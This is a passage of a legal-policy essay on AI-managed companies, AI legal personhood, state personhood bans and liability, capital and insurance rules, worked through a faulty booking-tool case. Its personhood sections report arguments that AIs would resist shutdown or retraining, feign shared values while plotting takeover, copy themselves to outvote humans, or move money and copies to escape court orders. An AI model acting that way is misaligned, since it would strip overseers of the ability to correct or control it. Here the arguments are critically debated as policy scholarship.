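A legal form that makes human shareholders optional doesn't forbid them, so it could cover both a company whose ordinary investor hands the management to software and a company with no human behind it. Only the second would be new in substance. Mentat notes that the DAO laws of Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, and even the schemes that put software in charge of a shell company, still assume a human somewhere in the chain.

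The AI agents could not own the shares unless they became legal persons, so a company with no human or corporate shareholder would have no owner. It would resemble Bayern's LLC without members, except that a legislature would have expressly approved it, while Bayern's LLC relies on a disputed reading of an operating agreement. Customers might also recognize it more easily, because they could see from its legal form that there might be nobody in charge.

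Most of the six questions have different answers when a company has no owner. A liability shield has no human to protect. More importantly, nobody has to add money to the company, so victims can collect only what it already holds, unless the law requires insurance or a guarantee from someone else. A court could order the company to stop, but it would have no director to question and nobody to punish for ignoring the order. It would have to enforce the order through the company's bank, its computing provider or the holder of its internet address, much as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO's website.

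In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that if algorithms gained the legal status that companies have, an algorithm could build up a fortune, invest it and become a person's landlord without having to obey any human. A Delaware AIC could also own the building, but its member could replace the manager or dissolve the company, and only that member could sue a tenant for the rent. If there were no human owner, the tenant could appeal only to the software.

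If Argentina allowed companies to operate without directors, those companies might be able to do business in other countries where courts follow the internal affairs doctrine. Other governments could refuse to register them locally or require them to appoint a human representative. The sponsors in Delaware would probably see such a law as proof that some jurisdiction will allow autonomous companies, while LoPucki's followers would see it as the start of the competition between jurisdictions that he feared.

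### The A-corp and penalties that reach the AIs

The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues is more ambitious than the AIC. It would let victims find a human owner and also give the AIs that run the company their own reason to avoid causing harm.

Identifiable humans would own each A-corp and would have to disclose their ownership and publicly record any change in it. An AI manager would hold the master key, and the law would treat any action signed with that key, or with a permission issued under it, as the A-corp's own. The A-corp couldn't escape a contract by arguing that one of its AIs had exceeded its role, because the law would not recognize that AI as a separate agent.

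Penalties would work, the argument goes, because an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own those resources. If the A-corp harms someone and pays damages, its AIs have less to spend on their goals, so they have a reason to take precautions even if they are indifferent to the law.

The same constraint is supposed to make the company behave like one stable agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the master key. If it gives the Copenhagen copy full control, that copy may spend the money on the wrong flight, and the Istanbul copy will have no legal remedy. So the Istanbul copy starts by letting the Copenhagen copy look up car services to the airport, and extends its permissions only if it proves reliable.

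The second copy may accept those terms because it can do nothing without resources. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a firm whose founders share a vision but hire stock clerks who don't. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, but A-corps whose managers do so too often will waste their assets and run out of money and computing power. In the long run, the surviving A-corps should be those whose most powerful AIs share a coherent set of goals. A court could then penalize the A-corp without working out how many AI agents it contained, which is how the design would provide thick identity.

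A serious objection is that the argument assumes an agent's goals stay much the same from the decision to the penalty. Owners replace models, rewrite instructions and clear memories, as the history of Luna's software shows. The AI agent that released the faulty booking tool might be gone by the time a court ordered damages. Human managers leave companies too, but they can lose a bonus or carry a damaged reputation to their next job.

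The A-corp's defenders could answer that each new manager inherits the remaining assets and has a reason to protect them. Selection also doesn't depend on any AI looking ahead, since a badly run A-corp loses its money. But selection works slowly, and it rewards both A-corps that cause no harm and those that profit from undetected harm. It also does little to restrain an AI manager with a short task, because one whose only goal is to launch the tool by Friday loses nothing it needs if the company collapses in March.

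Another risk is that a thief takes the master key and empties the account. Arbel and colleagues' rule appears to make those payments the A-corp's own acts, whereas a human company can argue that someone forged its signature. Courts could make an exception based on existing theft law, but the more exceptions they allow, the less a bank can rely on checking the signature alone.

Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage people to use the form. Courts could still pierce the corporate veil on the usual grounds, and Arbel and colleagues want them to be strict about it. They are also willing to expand the owners' liability if victims turn out to need it. Even so, a penalty can take no more from the AIs than the A-corp owns. That limit also gives owners a reason to divide a risky business among several small companies.

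The booking project would fit this form fairly easily. All three principals could own shares if the wallet holder agreed to be identified, and one AI agent would hold the master key. With $300,000 at stake, that agent would have a good reason to test the code before selling it. But it would have no more reason to be careful if the possible loss were $2 million than if it were $300,000.

| | Delaware's AIC | Milei's non-human corporation | A-corp |
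|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | One Delaware entity during the trial | No human owner required | Identifiable humans |
| Who manages it | An AI agent that the member appoints | AI agents or robots | The AIs that hold its keys |
| What capital it needs | A five-part test, with a minimum that the Secretary of State sets | Whatever the law requires, with possibly no owner to add more | Enough to keep a court from piercing the veil |
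| Whom the shield protects | The member, with exceptions | Any owners it has | Its human owners, with exceptions |
| Who can shut it down | The member, state officials or the Court of Chancery | A court or regulator, with possibly no human to carry out the order | A court can take the resources its AIs need to run |
| How a victim collects | From the AIC, then possibly from the member's required contributions | From the company, unless the law adds insurance or a guarantor | From the A-corp, then from the owners if a court pierces the veil |

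### The booking tool as an AIC

Ana's firm, Ben and the wallet holder can't all be members of one AIC, but they can together own a company that is its member. They could form an ordinary Delaware LLC, here called Holdings, in which each has a third. Holdings would apply to the committee, become the AIC's only member and contribute the $60,000. In their agreement as owners of Holdings, the three would settle how they share profits and who can vote to shut the AIC down.

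This takes planning, because the application must describe the business and its risks, and the committee normally has 30 days to decide and can take longer. Three AI agents that invent a project in a chat channel couldn't turn it into an AIC the same day. Holdings would also have to choose a manager, probably one of the three agents, and the other two would work under its direction.

The workaround makes the owners harder to trace. The AIC's certificate would name Holdings, but Delaware's public records don't list an LLC's members. The committee could ask for the owners' names and refuse an application that left out the wallet holder, but a customer looking at the public record would still find only Holdings.

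Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $50,000, an invented figure. If the wallet holder dropped out, the remaining $40,000 would be too little, and Ana's firm and Ben would have to add more than $10,000. If all three contributed, the fourth condition of the capital test would apply as follows.

| Time | Assets | Claims counted | Assets must exceed | Does the AIC pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
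| Before the first sale | $60,000 | $0 | $50,000 | Yes |
| After the sales, with no known claims | $300,000 | $0 | $50,000 | Yes |
| After a $2 million claim, counted in full | $300,000 | $2 million | $2.05 million | No |
| After the same claim, counted at a 10 percent chance of success | $300,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

The draft includes contingent liabilities but doesn't explain how to value them. If a court counted every claim in full, a competitor could make an AIC fail the test by filing a baseless lawsuit for a large sum. Bankruptcy courts often reduce a contingent debt according to the chance that it will become payable. Under that approach, the AIC here passes if the customers' claim has less than a 12.5 percent chance of success. The chance seems much higher than that once engineers have confirmed the flaw.

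Even then, the claim wouldn't remove Holdings' protection for everything the AIC had done. Section 81-303 depends on the AIC's capital at the time of the act or omission. Suppose again that copies sold before the first complaints caused $1.2 million of the losses and later copies caused $800,000. Holdings would probably keep its protection for the earlier sales, but the customers could argue that the AIC was Holdings' instrument or agent in the later ones.

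Both sides could dispute the dates. Holdings would say the relevant act was writing the flaw, when the AIC had no debts and $60,000 in the bank. The customers would say each sale was a separate act, and that failing to warn existing users was an omission that continued for weeks. They might also argue that the liability existed from the first faulty sale, even though nobody had noticed it. If a court accepted that, the shield could disappear whenever the AIC caused a large enough loss, because in hindsight it would always have had too little capital.

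If the AIC kept its $300,000 treasury in cryptocurrency, it might fail the separate cash requirement. Holdings could then lose its protection even if no one had made a claim against the company.

If the claim is counted in full, the duty to contribute would require Holdings to add more than $1.75 million, to bring the AIC's assets above $2.05 million. If the creditors could enforce that duty, and Holdings had the money, the customers would recover their entire loss. Under the narrower reading, the AIC already holds more than the $50,000 minimum, so Holdings owes nothing and the customers share the AIC's $300,000.

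Holdings probably wouldn't have $1.75 million anyway. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to stay that way. Ana's firm and Ben would have a second liability shield as owners of an ordinary LLC, and the customers would have to pierce that one too.

The AIC might not even have $300,000 left. Before the complaints, it could have paid almost $250,000 to Holdings and still met the $50,000 minimum. The AI agent could have approved that payment alone. A customer could challenge the payment by arguing that $50,000 was not enough capital for this kind of business, but would have to prove what a sensible amount would have been.

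The committee could prevent most of this by attaching conditions to its approval. It might require Ana's firm and Ben to guarantee the AIC's debts up to a fixed sum, or require Holdings to keep a reserve. Ana's lawyer would then have to explain why her client should accept those terms and pay $1,000 a year, when an Ohio LLC costs $99 to form and can register without a guarantee from its owners.

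## Deciding whether AI itself should be a legal person

Under Delaware's draft bill, the AIC would be the legal person and the AI agent would only manage it. The AIC would own the booking tool and owe the $2 million, and its member could dismiss the agent the next day. A different proposal would make the agent itself a legal person, so that it could own the tool and the customers could sue it directly.

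People often confuse making an AI a legal person with letting an AI run a corporation, which is already a legal person. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) asks whether an AI should be able to own property, sign contracts or sue, and cites President Milei's non-human corporation as one of the proposals to allow this. But in Milei's plan the corporation would have those rights, as corporations already do, and the software would run it.

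Chesterman separates instrumental reasons for giving AI systems legal personhood from inherent ones. An instrumental reason is that the status would be useful, for example by giving accident victims someone to sue. An inherent reason is that the AI system deserves the status, perhaps because it can suffer. Only inherent reasons depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

### Solum's machine trustee

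In an early analysis, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee. He imagined it taking over in stages. At first a human trustee asks the program for investment advice. Later the program makes nearly every decision and the human only signs. Finally, someone setting up a trust wants to leave the human out, to save the fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement.

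Solum considered the objection that a program could not compensate anyone if it broke its duties, and answered that insurance could pay. He also considered the objection that a program could not use judgment when something happened that its designers had not foreseen. That objection was strong in 1992, but it is much weaker now that AI agents negotiate with suppliers and interview job applicants.

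He also asked whether an AI system could claim constitutional rights, such as freedom from slavery. He thought people would have good reason to treat a system as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive scientists found that its inner processes resembled those of a human mind.

The trustee example shows that personhood for AI is workable, but not that anyone needs it. A company could act as trustee, follow the program's advice and buy the same insurance. The beneficiaries would get the same investment decisions and could also sue the company.

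### Europe's "electronic persons"

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. The most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that no existing model of personhood suited a robot. If its status were modeled on a human being's, it would have human rights, such as a right to dignity or pay. The company and the trust were also unsuitable models, because humans direct a company and a trust ultimately needs a human trustee. The experts added that the proposal overestimated what robots could do.

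The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality. The experts' point about capability is weaker now because it relied on what machines could do in 2018. Their point about companies is still good, because a court can question and punish a company's human owners and directors.

Chesterman makes the related objection that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages. A claim against the car would be useless to an injured pedestrian if the car owned nothing.

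### Whether the AI agent would pay instead of Ben

Many opponents fear that companies would use AI personhood to avoid liability. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights and could protect firms from accountability. It also rejects the argument that AI's inherent qualities could entitle it to personhood, maintaining that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

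Companies already try to avoid liability for what their chatbots say, even though chatbots are not legal persons. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI defended a Florida lawsuit that a mother brought over its chatbot after her son's suicide. The company denied that the chatbot was a product and argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI also invoked free speech in another suicide case, in a document that described ChatGPT as offered "as is". If a chatbot were a legal person, its developer could also argue that the chatbot, not the company, had spoken.

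A shield would also give developers a bad incentive. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* points out that if only sufficiently autonomous AI protected its developer, developers would do best to release only systems that autonomous. Those systems might also be the hardest to control. The law professor Nadia Banteka, whose work the essay discusses, has instead proposed that the more autonomous an AI system is, the more reluctant the law should be to grant it personhood.

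Making AI agents legal persons could hurt the customers in the worked case. Suppose a legislature had done this for the three agents before they met. The agents could then be the partners, and the customers could take the agents' $300,000 treasury. If Ana's firm and Ben owed nothing further, the customers would lose $1.7 million.

But personhood could also increase what Ben owes. The UK taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI because only a legal person can commit a wrong. If Ben's AI agent were a person, that obstacle would disappear, and a court could compare the agent to an employee. Ben might then have to pay for the agent's carelessness even if he had been careful himself.

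The objection therefore depends on whether the AI agent's liability would replace its principal's or be added to it. A statute could specify that it be added. Supporters would then have to explain what the customers gain from suing the agent, since Ben, its principal, would owe the money anyway. Their best answer is that some AI agents have no principal.

### Ships and AI agents without owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. They would choose an AI's obligations according to what is useful in a particular setting, rather than what the AI really is. A legislature could therefore make an AI agent subject to sanctions without letting it vote.

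Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue. They compare this agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. Officials can arrest it in port, and if no owner comes to defend it, a court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

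A lawsuit could name the 422 casks of wine as the defendant without making them a person, and Alexander and colleagues would treat the ship the same way. A court could therefore take an ownerless AI agent's money without recognizing the agent as a person. American prosecutors already bring such cases against cryptocurrency, including one in 2020 against about 69,370 bitcoins.

An AI agent is also much harder to arrest than a ship. A ship has no copies, but an AI agent's software may still be running on other machines after a court seizes one copy. If the model is open-source, auctioning it would raise almost nothing, because buyers can download it for free. A court cannot imprison software either. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could instead cut a law-breaking AI off from computing power, but this would work only if every provider complied and the agent had no copies elsewhere.

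Leibo and colleagues' answer to copying is "addressability". The law would attach the obligations to a stable identity that courts and creditors could find, such as a register entry or a cryptographic address. A copy that left the address would leave the money behind. This answer is persuasive if the agent needs what is held at the address, but an agent that moved its money first, or could earn more under another name, would lose little by leaving.

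A registered address that holds money, makes contracts and can lose its assets in a lawsuit is also very close to a company. It would fit well with Alexander and colleagues' account of corporate persons as organizations that exist because the law creates them. Unlike a company, it would have no owner, which again raises the problem with Bayern's LLC and Milei's corporation that no one has to add money when the account is empty.

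Suppose no human is behind the third wallet and its AI agent is a legal person and a partner. The agent's default share of the unpaid $1.7 million would be about $566,667. But its money was in the treasury, which the customers have already taken. If it has no other assets, Ana's firm and Ben must cover its share, so each would pay $850,000, as they would if the wallet holder were human and missing. Personhood would help them only if the law also made the agent hold a reserve or buy insurance.

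### Property as a reason to keep the peace

The arguments so far concern compensation after an accident. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, focus more on preventing a catastrophe. They expect AI companies to build systems that make long-term plans and pursue goals humans do not share. Humans would want to switch such systems off or retrain them, and the systems would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes violence more likely, because an AI that cannot own anything would lose nothing by resorting to it.

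They analyze the conflict with game theory. In an example with invented numbers, humans and AIs each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If one side attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

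Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both sides, and either side could stop dealing with a partner that cheats. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so a side that expects the other to stay peaceful now does better by staying peaceful too.

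Even with these numbers, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by striking first, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Contracts make peace a stable outcome, but the parties have to trust each other enough to reach it. The gains from trade also have to stay larger than the gains from taking everything. That may be true while AIs need humans to run power stations and build chips, but it is less obvious once they can do that work themselves.

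*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that as long as humans deny AIs the right to apply human values to themselves, AIs will only pretend to share those values while plotting a takeover. It therefore proposes protecting AIs from any interference they haven't consented to. But developers correct a model's faults by retraining it. If a model with harmful goals could refuse retraining, its developer would lose one of the main ways to make it safe.

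Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest if humans cannot reliably control advanced AI but can still offer it something it wants. Developers who can correct or switch off their systems at will don't need to bargain with them. If developers lack that control and the AI needs nothing from them, a contract gives it little reason to restrain itself.

### *The Rights Monster* and the off-switch

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against AI personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute.

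Some opponents of inherent personhood argue that a person has to be a single, lasting subject of good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, a frontier system can run as many copies at once, and it is hard to say which copy would be the person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how serious the opposite error could be, because if AI systems can suffer, a programmer could create billions of suffering beings with a few keystrokes. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would avoid both dangers by stopping all research that might produce a sentient AI.

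Hoel and Aguirre object to corporate-style personhood for AI whether or not it is conscious. They argue that almost any right would start a slide toward human disempowerment. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel explains that AIs are easier to sympathize with than companies and can argue for their own rights. If they ever won the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons, meaning human beings, to keep control of AI systems, and they want the systems registered and their decisions readable by humans in court.

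One reply draws on Leibo and colleagues' idea that rights can be granted separately. Companies have owned property for centuries without being able to vote in elections, so lawmakers can evidently grant one right and withhold another. AI Frontiers proposes banning AI from voting or accessing bank accounts, rather than denying it every legal status. Hoel would answer that companies' rights grew over time and now include spending money to influence elections.

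Another reply is that giving AI rights need not mean losing control of it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suppose that some future AI has a fundamental right to continued existence, and ask whether American law would still allow humans to switch it off. They conclude that it would in almost every case relevant to safety, provided the shutdown was reversible. The operator would save the system's weights and current state, and a reviewer would check periodically whether it was safe to restart. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

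This is a good answer to the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but a weaker one to the worry about power. An AI with money could hire lawyers to contest each suspension, and the switch would not stop copies running elsewhere. Whether Hoel and Aguirre are right depends mostly on whether legislatures could grant a few narrow rights and then refuse to grant more, and the history of companies supports both sides.

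Hoel and Aguirre also oppose Delaware's plan, which they say would give an AI agent corporate rights in practice. Legally, the AIC would hold those rights, not the agent, just as a human chief executive does not acquire a company's rights by running it. But if the agent decides how the company spends its money, it gets much of the benefit of those rights, so the member's power to dismiss it matters a great deal.

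### What the state laws forbid

The four state laws described as bans on AI personhood do not all work the same way. Idaho's came first. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's law forbids courts and legislative bodies to grant AI personhood or recognize it.

Liebman found that North Dakota's legislature removed similar wording from its 2023 bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee also chose a definition, which since April 2026 has excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, which records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. Judges use such a definition to read existing statutes, but the legislature can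 still give an AI agent a particular right later, using different wording.

The sponsor of Idaho's bill, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about rights for animals and nature. Liebman recounts that her first draft denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes humans, and made no exception for corporations. A second draft fixed both problems. When a senator asked why corporations should be persons if other nonhumans could not be, Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations.

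Later bills address AI more directly. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* finds nearly identical text in several states and very little organized opposition. Some sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software, and others give religious reasons. The Oklahoma House passed one of these bills by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Oklahoma still had no such law in September.

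Ohio's House Bill 469 was pending in June 2026 and will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their session ends on December 31. *The Personhood Predicament*, by Paul, Weiss, gives the bill's official title as "Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood". According to AI Frontiers, bills of this type list things an AI cannot do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm.

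The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, is challenging the Utah law in court. It argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

### Whether a ban reaches a company that AI manages

These laws probably do not stop an AI agent from running a company in practice, because the company would be the legal person, as with Bayern's LLC. AI Frontiers writes that the laws leave the question open. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI.

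Idaho's exception for companies protects the kinds of business entity that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022, which include the ordinary LLC but not the AIC. If Delaware created the AIC and an AIC sued a customer in Idaho, the customer could argue that the exception did not cover it. The AIC could reply that it didn't need the exception, because it is a company and not an artificial intelligence. That is the better reading, although Liebman notes that a corporation is arguably an "inanimate object", which the law also excludes.

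Tennessee's definition could matter more for who can hold corporate office. Where a statute requires a company's manager to be a person, an AI agent no longer qualifies. The Tennessee sponsors had this in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. Ohio's bill would expressly bar AI from such office. A human manager could still simply approve whatever the software recommends, because none of these laws regulates how much a manager may delegate.

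### Closing the question or leaving it open

In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) expects pressure for AI personhood to succeed eventually unless lawmakers resist it. Because law develops by analogy, advocates could argue that AI should have the same rights courts have given corporations. Ehrett would have the law treat AI as a tool and reaffirm product liability. If some special status became unavoidable, he would prefer to build on animal law, which can protect animals from cruelty without letting them own property or bear liability in their owners' place.

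AI Frontiers argues against deciding now. It accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons and that existing law can handle the harm they cause. But more advanced AI agents might respond to legal penalties, and scientists disagree about whether AI could become conscious. It favors small trials of limited legal status over a general ban. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) similarly objects that the state laws close the question permanently.

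That overstates the bans' effect, since a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. Granting personhood might be harder to undo. An AI agent with property could pay people to lobby on its behalf, and its creditors and business partners would also lose out if it stopped being a legal person. This is a good reason to be slow to grant personhood, but it doesn't show that a state needs a ban, because AI agents aren't legal persons today.

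A ban on AI personhood mainly guards against a judge recognizing an AI agent as a person without waiting for the legislature. Judges have shown little interest in doing so. Liebman, who wishes they were bolder, criticizes them for repeatedly telling animal-rights advocates to take their case to lawmakers. Ehrett's concern about analogy is more plausible for smaller steps, such as a court protecting a chatbot's output as speech. A law that only denies personhood might not prevent those steps, because a company can claim the speech right for itself or, as Character.AI did, on behalf of its users, without asking anyone to treat the chatbot as a person.

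## Setting capital, insurance and liability so that developers take care

The customers in the worked case want someone to repay their $2 million. A legislator also has to think about how to prevent the next faulty tool. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it, but limited liability weakens that reason because Ana's firm and Ben gain less from testing the code before they sell it.

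Much of the work of preventing harm from AI agents is alignment, which means making a system reliably do what people want without taking harmful shortcuts. The developer does most of this while training and testing the model. A deployer can add instructions, spending limits and checks, but usually can't fix the model itself.

### When alignment work pays

The standard economic model of liability assumes that a firm buys a precaution if it costs less than it saves in expected damages, meaning the chance of harm multiplied by what the firm would have to pay. Suppose a precaution costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from p to q. If the accident would cause a loss of H, society benefits from the precaution when c is less than (p − q) × H. The firm instead compares c with (p − q) × L, where L is the part of the loss it would have to pay.

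Suppose $500,000 of alignment work a year lowers the annual chance of a $100 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The work saves society an average of $1 million a year, twice its cost. But a company with only $5 million to lose saves 1 percent of $5 million, or $50,000, so it won't pay for the work. Neither will a rich developer that expects to pay only 10 percent of the loss, because it saves $100,000. A developer recoups the cost only if it expects to bear at least $50 million of the loss.

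The company with $5 million is judgment-proof because it could not pay the full $100 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes such firms with a model of accidents. It counts insurance along with assets, so a small firm with enough cover is not judgment-proof. The rich developer could pay the whole $100 million, but the law leaves most of the loss with other people, and extra capital would not change that.

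These sums leave out lost customers and bad publicity, which could make both firms more careful than the model predicts.

### One business in a hundred companies

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, asks when limited liability for AI entities is compatible with efficient care, meaning that someone takes every precaution worth its cost to society. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) sets out his argument. He treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, so much of the argument also applies to ordinary companies that AI agents run.

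Zucca starts with the low cost of creating such entities. Suppose a business with $5 million sells the booking tool in 100 cities. It moves its operations in each city into a separate LLC with $50,000. Ohio charges $99 to file for an LLC, so all 100 would cost $9,900. If the tool fails in one city and costs customers there $2 million, that city's LLC can pay only 2.5 percent of the loss, which the original company could have paid in full.

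The owner's reason to take care shrinks too. Suppose an engineer could lower the chance of that failure in one city from 1 percent to 0.5 percent for $4,000 a year. This would save the city's customers an average of $10,000 a year. The original company would have saved nearly as much in damages, but the new one would save $250.

A minimum of $50,000 per company, the invented figure from the AIC example, would change nothing, because each of the hundred companies already holds that much. Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each entity lose their effect, and that even entities that combine a few units preserve most of the liability shield. If the business put five cities into each company, each would have $250,000, only an eighth of the $2 million loss.

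Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for the A-corp's owners "absent countervailing evidence", and the low cost of splitting seems to be such evidence.

Companies that run on the same model can also fail together, which makes them hard to insure. Suppose each of the hundred has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If the failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about two claims a year, and $6 million would cover the claims in 99.5 percent of years. If the failures all come from one defect in the model, the average loss is still $2 million a year, but the insurer must pay $100 million in a year when the defect appears.

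Deployers can do little about such a defect, so Zucca argues that the developer's incentives matter most. Under current rules, he writes, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares this to securitization, in which a lender packages its loans and sells them to investors. Like the lender, the developer passes on a risk it created. The victims take on that risk as investors would, but without the chance to set a price for it.

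Financial rules make the lender keep at least 5 percent of a securitization. Zucca notes that this rule has a different purpose, but he uses it to show how far existing practice is from efficient care, which would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. In the example, the hundred companies can pay $5 million of a shared $100 million loss, leaving $95 million. The $500,000 of alignment work would save the developer $47,500 a year if it owed 5 percent of the remainder, and $950,000 if it owed all of it.

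A developer that expected to owe a little over half of the loss would have enough reason to do that work, but later precautions often reduce risk less per dollar. If spending another $400,000 would lower the chance of the loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, society's expected losses would fall by $500,000. The developer would benefit only if it expected to pay more than $80 million when the loss occurred.

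If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer liable for the full harm, including the part that deployers could pay. This is probably because deployers will pay extra for a model they can see is safer, but not for safety they can't check.

He also criticizes capital rules based on solvency. Insurance regulators require a firm to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. If a shared defect has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in a year, a firm with no other risks would meet that requirement without holding any capital. If the loss were $100 million, lowering the chance to 0.1 percent would save society $300,000 a year on average, but the firm would gain almost nothing.

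Zucca's remedy would aggregate liability across entities under common control. It would also make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by their effects on incentives as well as on solvency.

Aggregation would let the customers in one city collect their $2 million from all hundred companies. But it would be hard to apply to companies whose owners only appear to be unrelated, especially in states that don't record who owns an LLC. It would also burden honest businesses. A bank that lends to the Cleveland company would have to investigate the other 99, since a failure in any of them could use up the money meant to repay the loan.

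### Requiring capital or insurance

The table applies five remedies to the $500,000 of alignment work. Lawmakers could combine several of them.

| Remedy | Who gains a reason to align the AI agent | What the work saves them each year |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of $100 million | The company that has to hold it, and its owners | $1 million |
| Compulsory insurance for the whole loss | The insured company, through its premium | $1 million if the insurer can check the work, otherwise nothing |
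| Strict liability | Whoever the law makes liable | $50,000 with assets of $5 million, or $1 million with assets of $100 million |
| Punitive damages for near misses, with assets of $5 million | Whoever the law makes liable | $1 million if there are 19 near misses for every disaster |
| Developer liability for what deployers can't pay | The developer | $950,000 |

A capital requirement works because the owners can lose what they have put in. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement may improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take, but may also exclude people whose activity is worthwhile. For example, a startup that does the alignment work would still cause expected harm of $1 million a year. Even if its product were worth $10 million a year to customers, the startup would have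 to stay out of the market if it lacked the required $100 million.

Regulators can also misjudge how much capital a firm has. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* gives the example of 2008, when losses on derivatives revealed that some firms thought to be well capitalized were not. The essay also describes an "incidence problem", in which a later financial loss may not fall on whatever made the decision. The A-corp has the same problem.

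Insurance lets a small firm take part without holding $100 million. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $2 million a year and falls to $1 million once the developer does the alignment work. If the insurer can't tell whether a firm has done the work, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same. The careful firm then spends $500,000 and saves nothing on its premium, so it has even less reason to do the work than when it was uninsured with $5 million at risk. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance helps when insurers can observe care but can weaken the incentive to take care when they can't.

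Insurers may not have enough information or money to cover extreme AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers set prices from a stable record of past losses, which AI is too new and fast-changing to have. A catastrophe could also exceed the capital of any single insurer.

AIUC, a company that sells insurance and audits for AI, tries to replace the missing loss records with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC also plans to structure its financial incentives to avoid the race to the bottom that affected credit rating agencies before 2008. An insurer that also audits its customers can attract business by passing them too easily. Test results are a weaker basis for pricing insurance than actual claims, since nobody knows how often a failure in a test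 leads to a loss in real use.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes applying this rule to advanced AI, as courts already apply it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. With AI, they might ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

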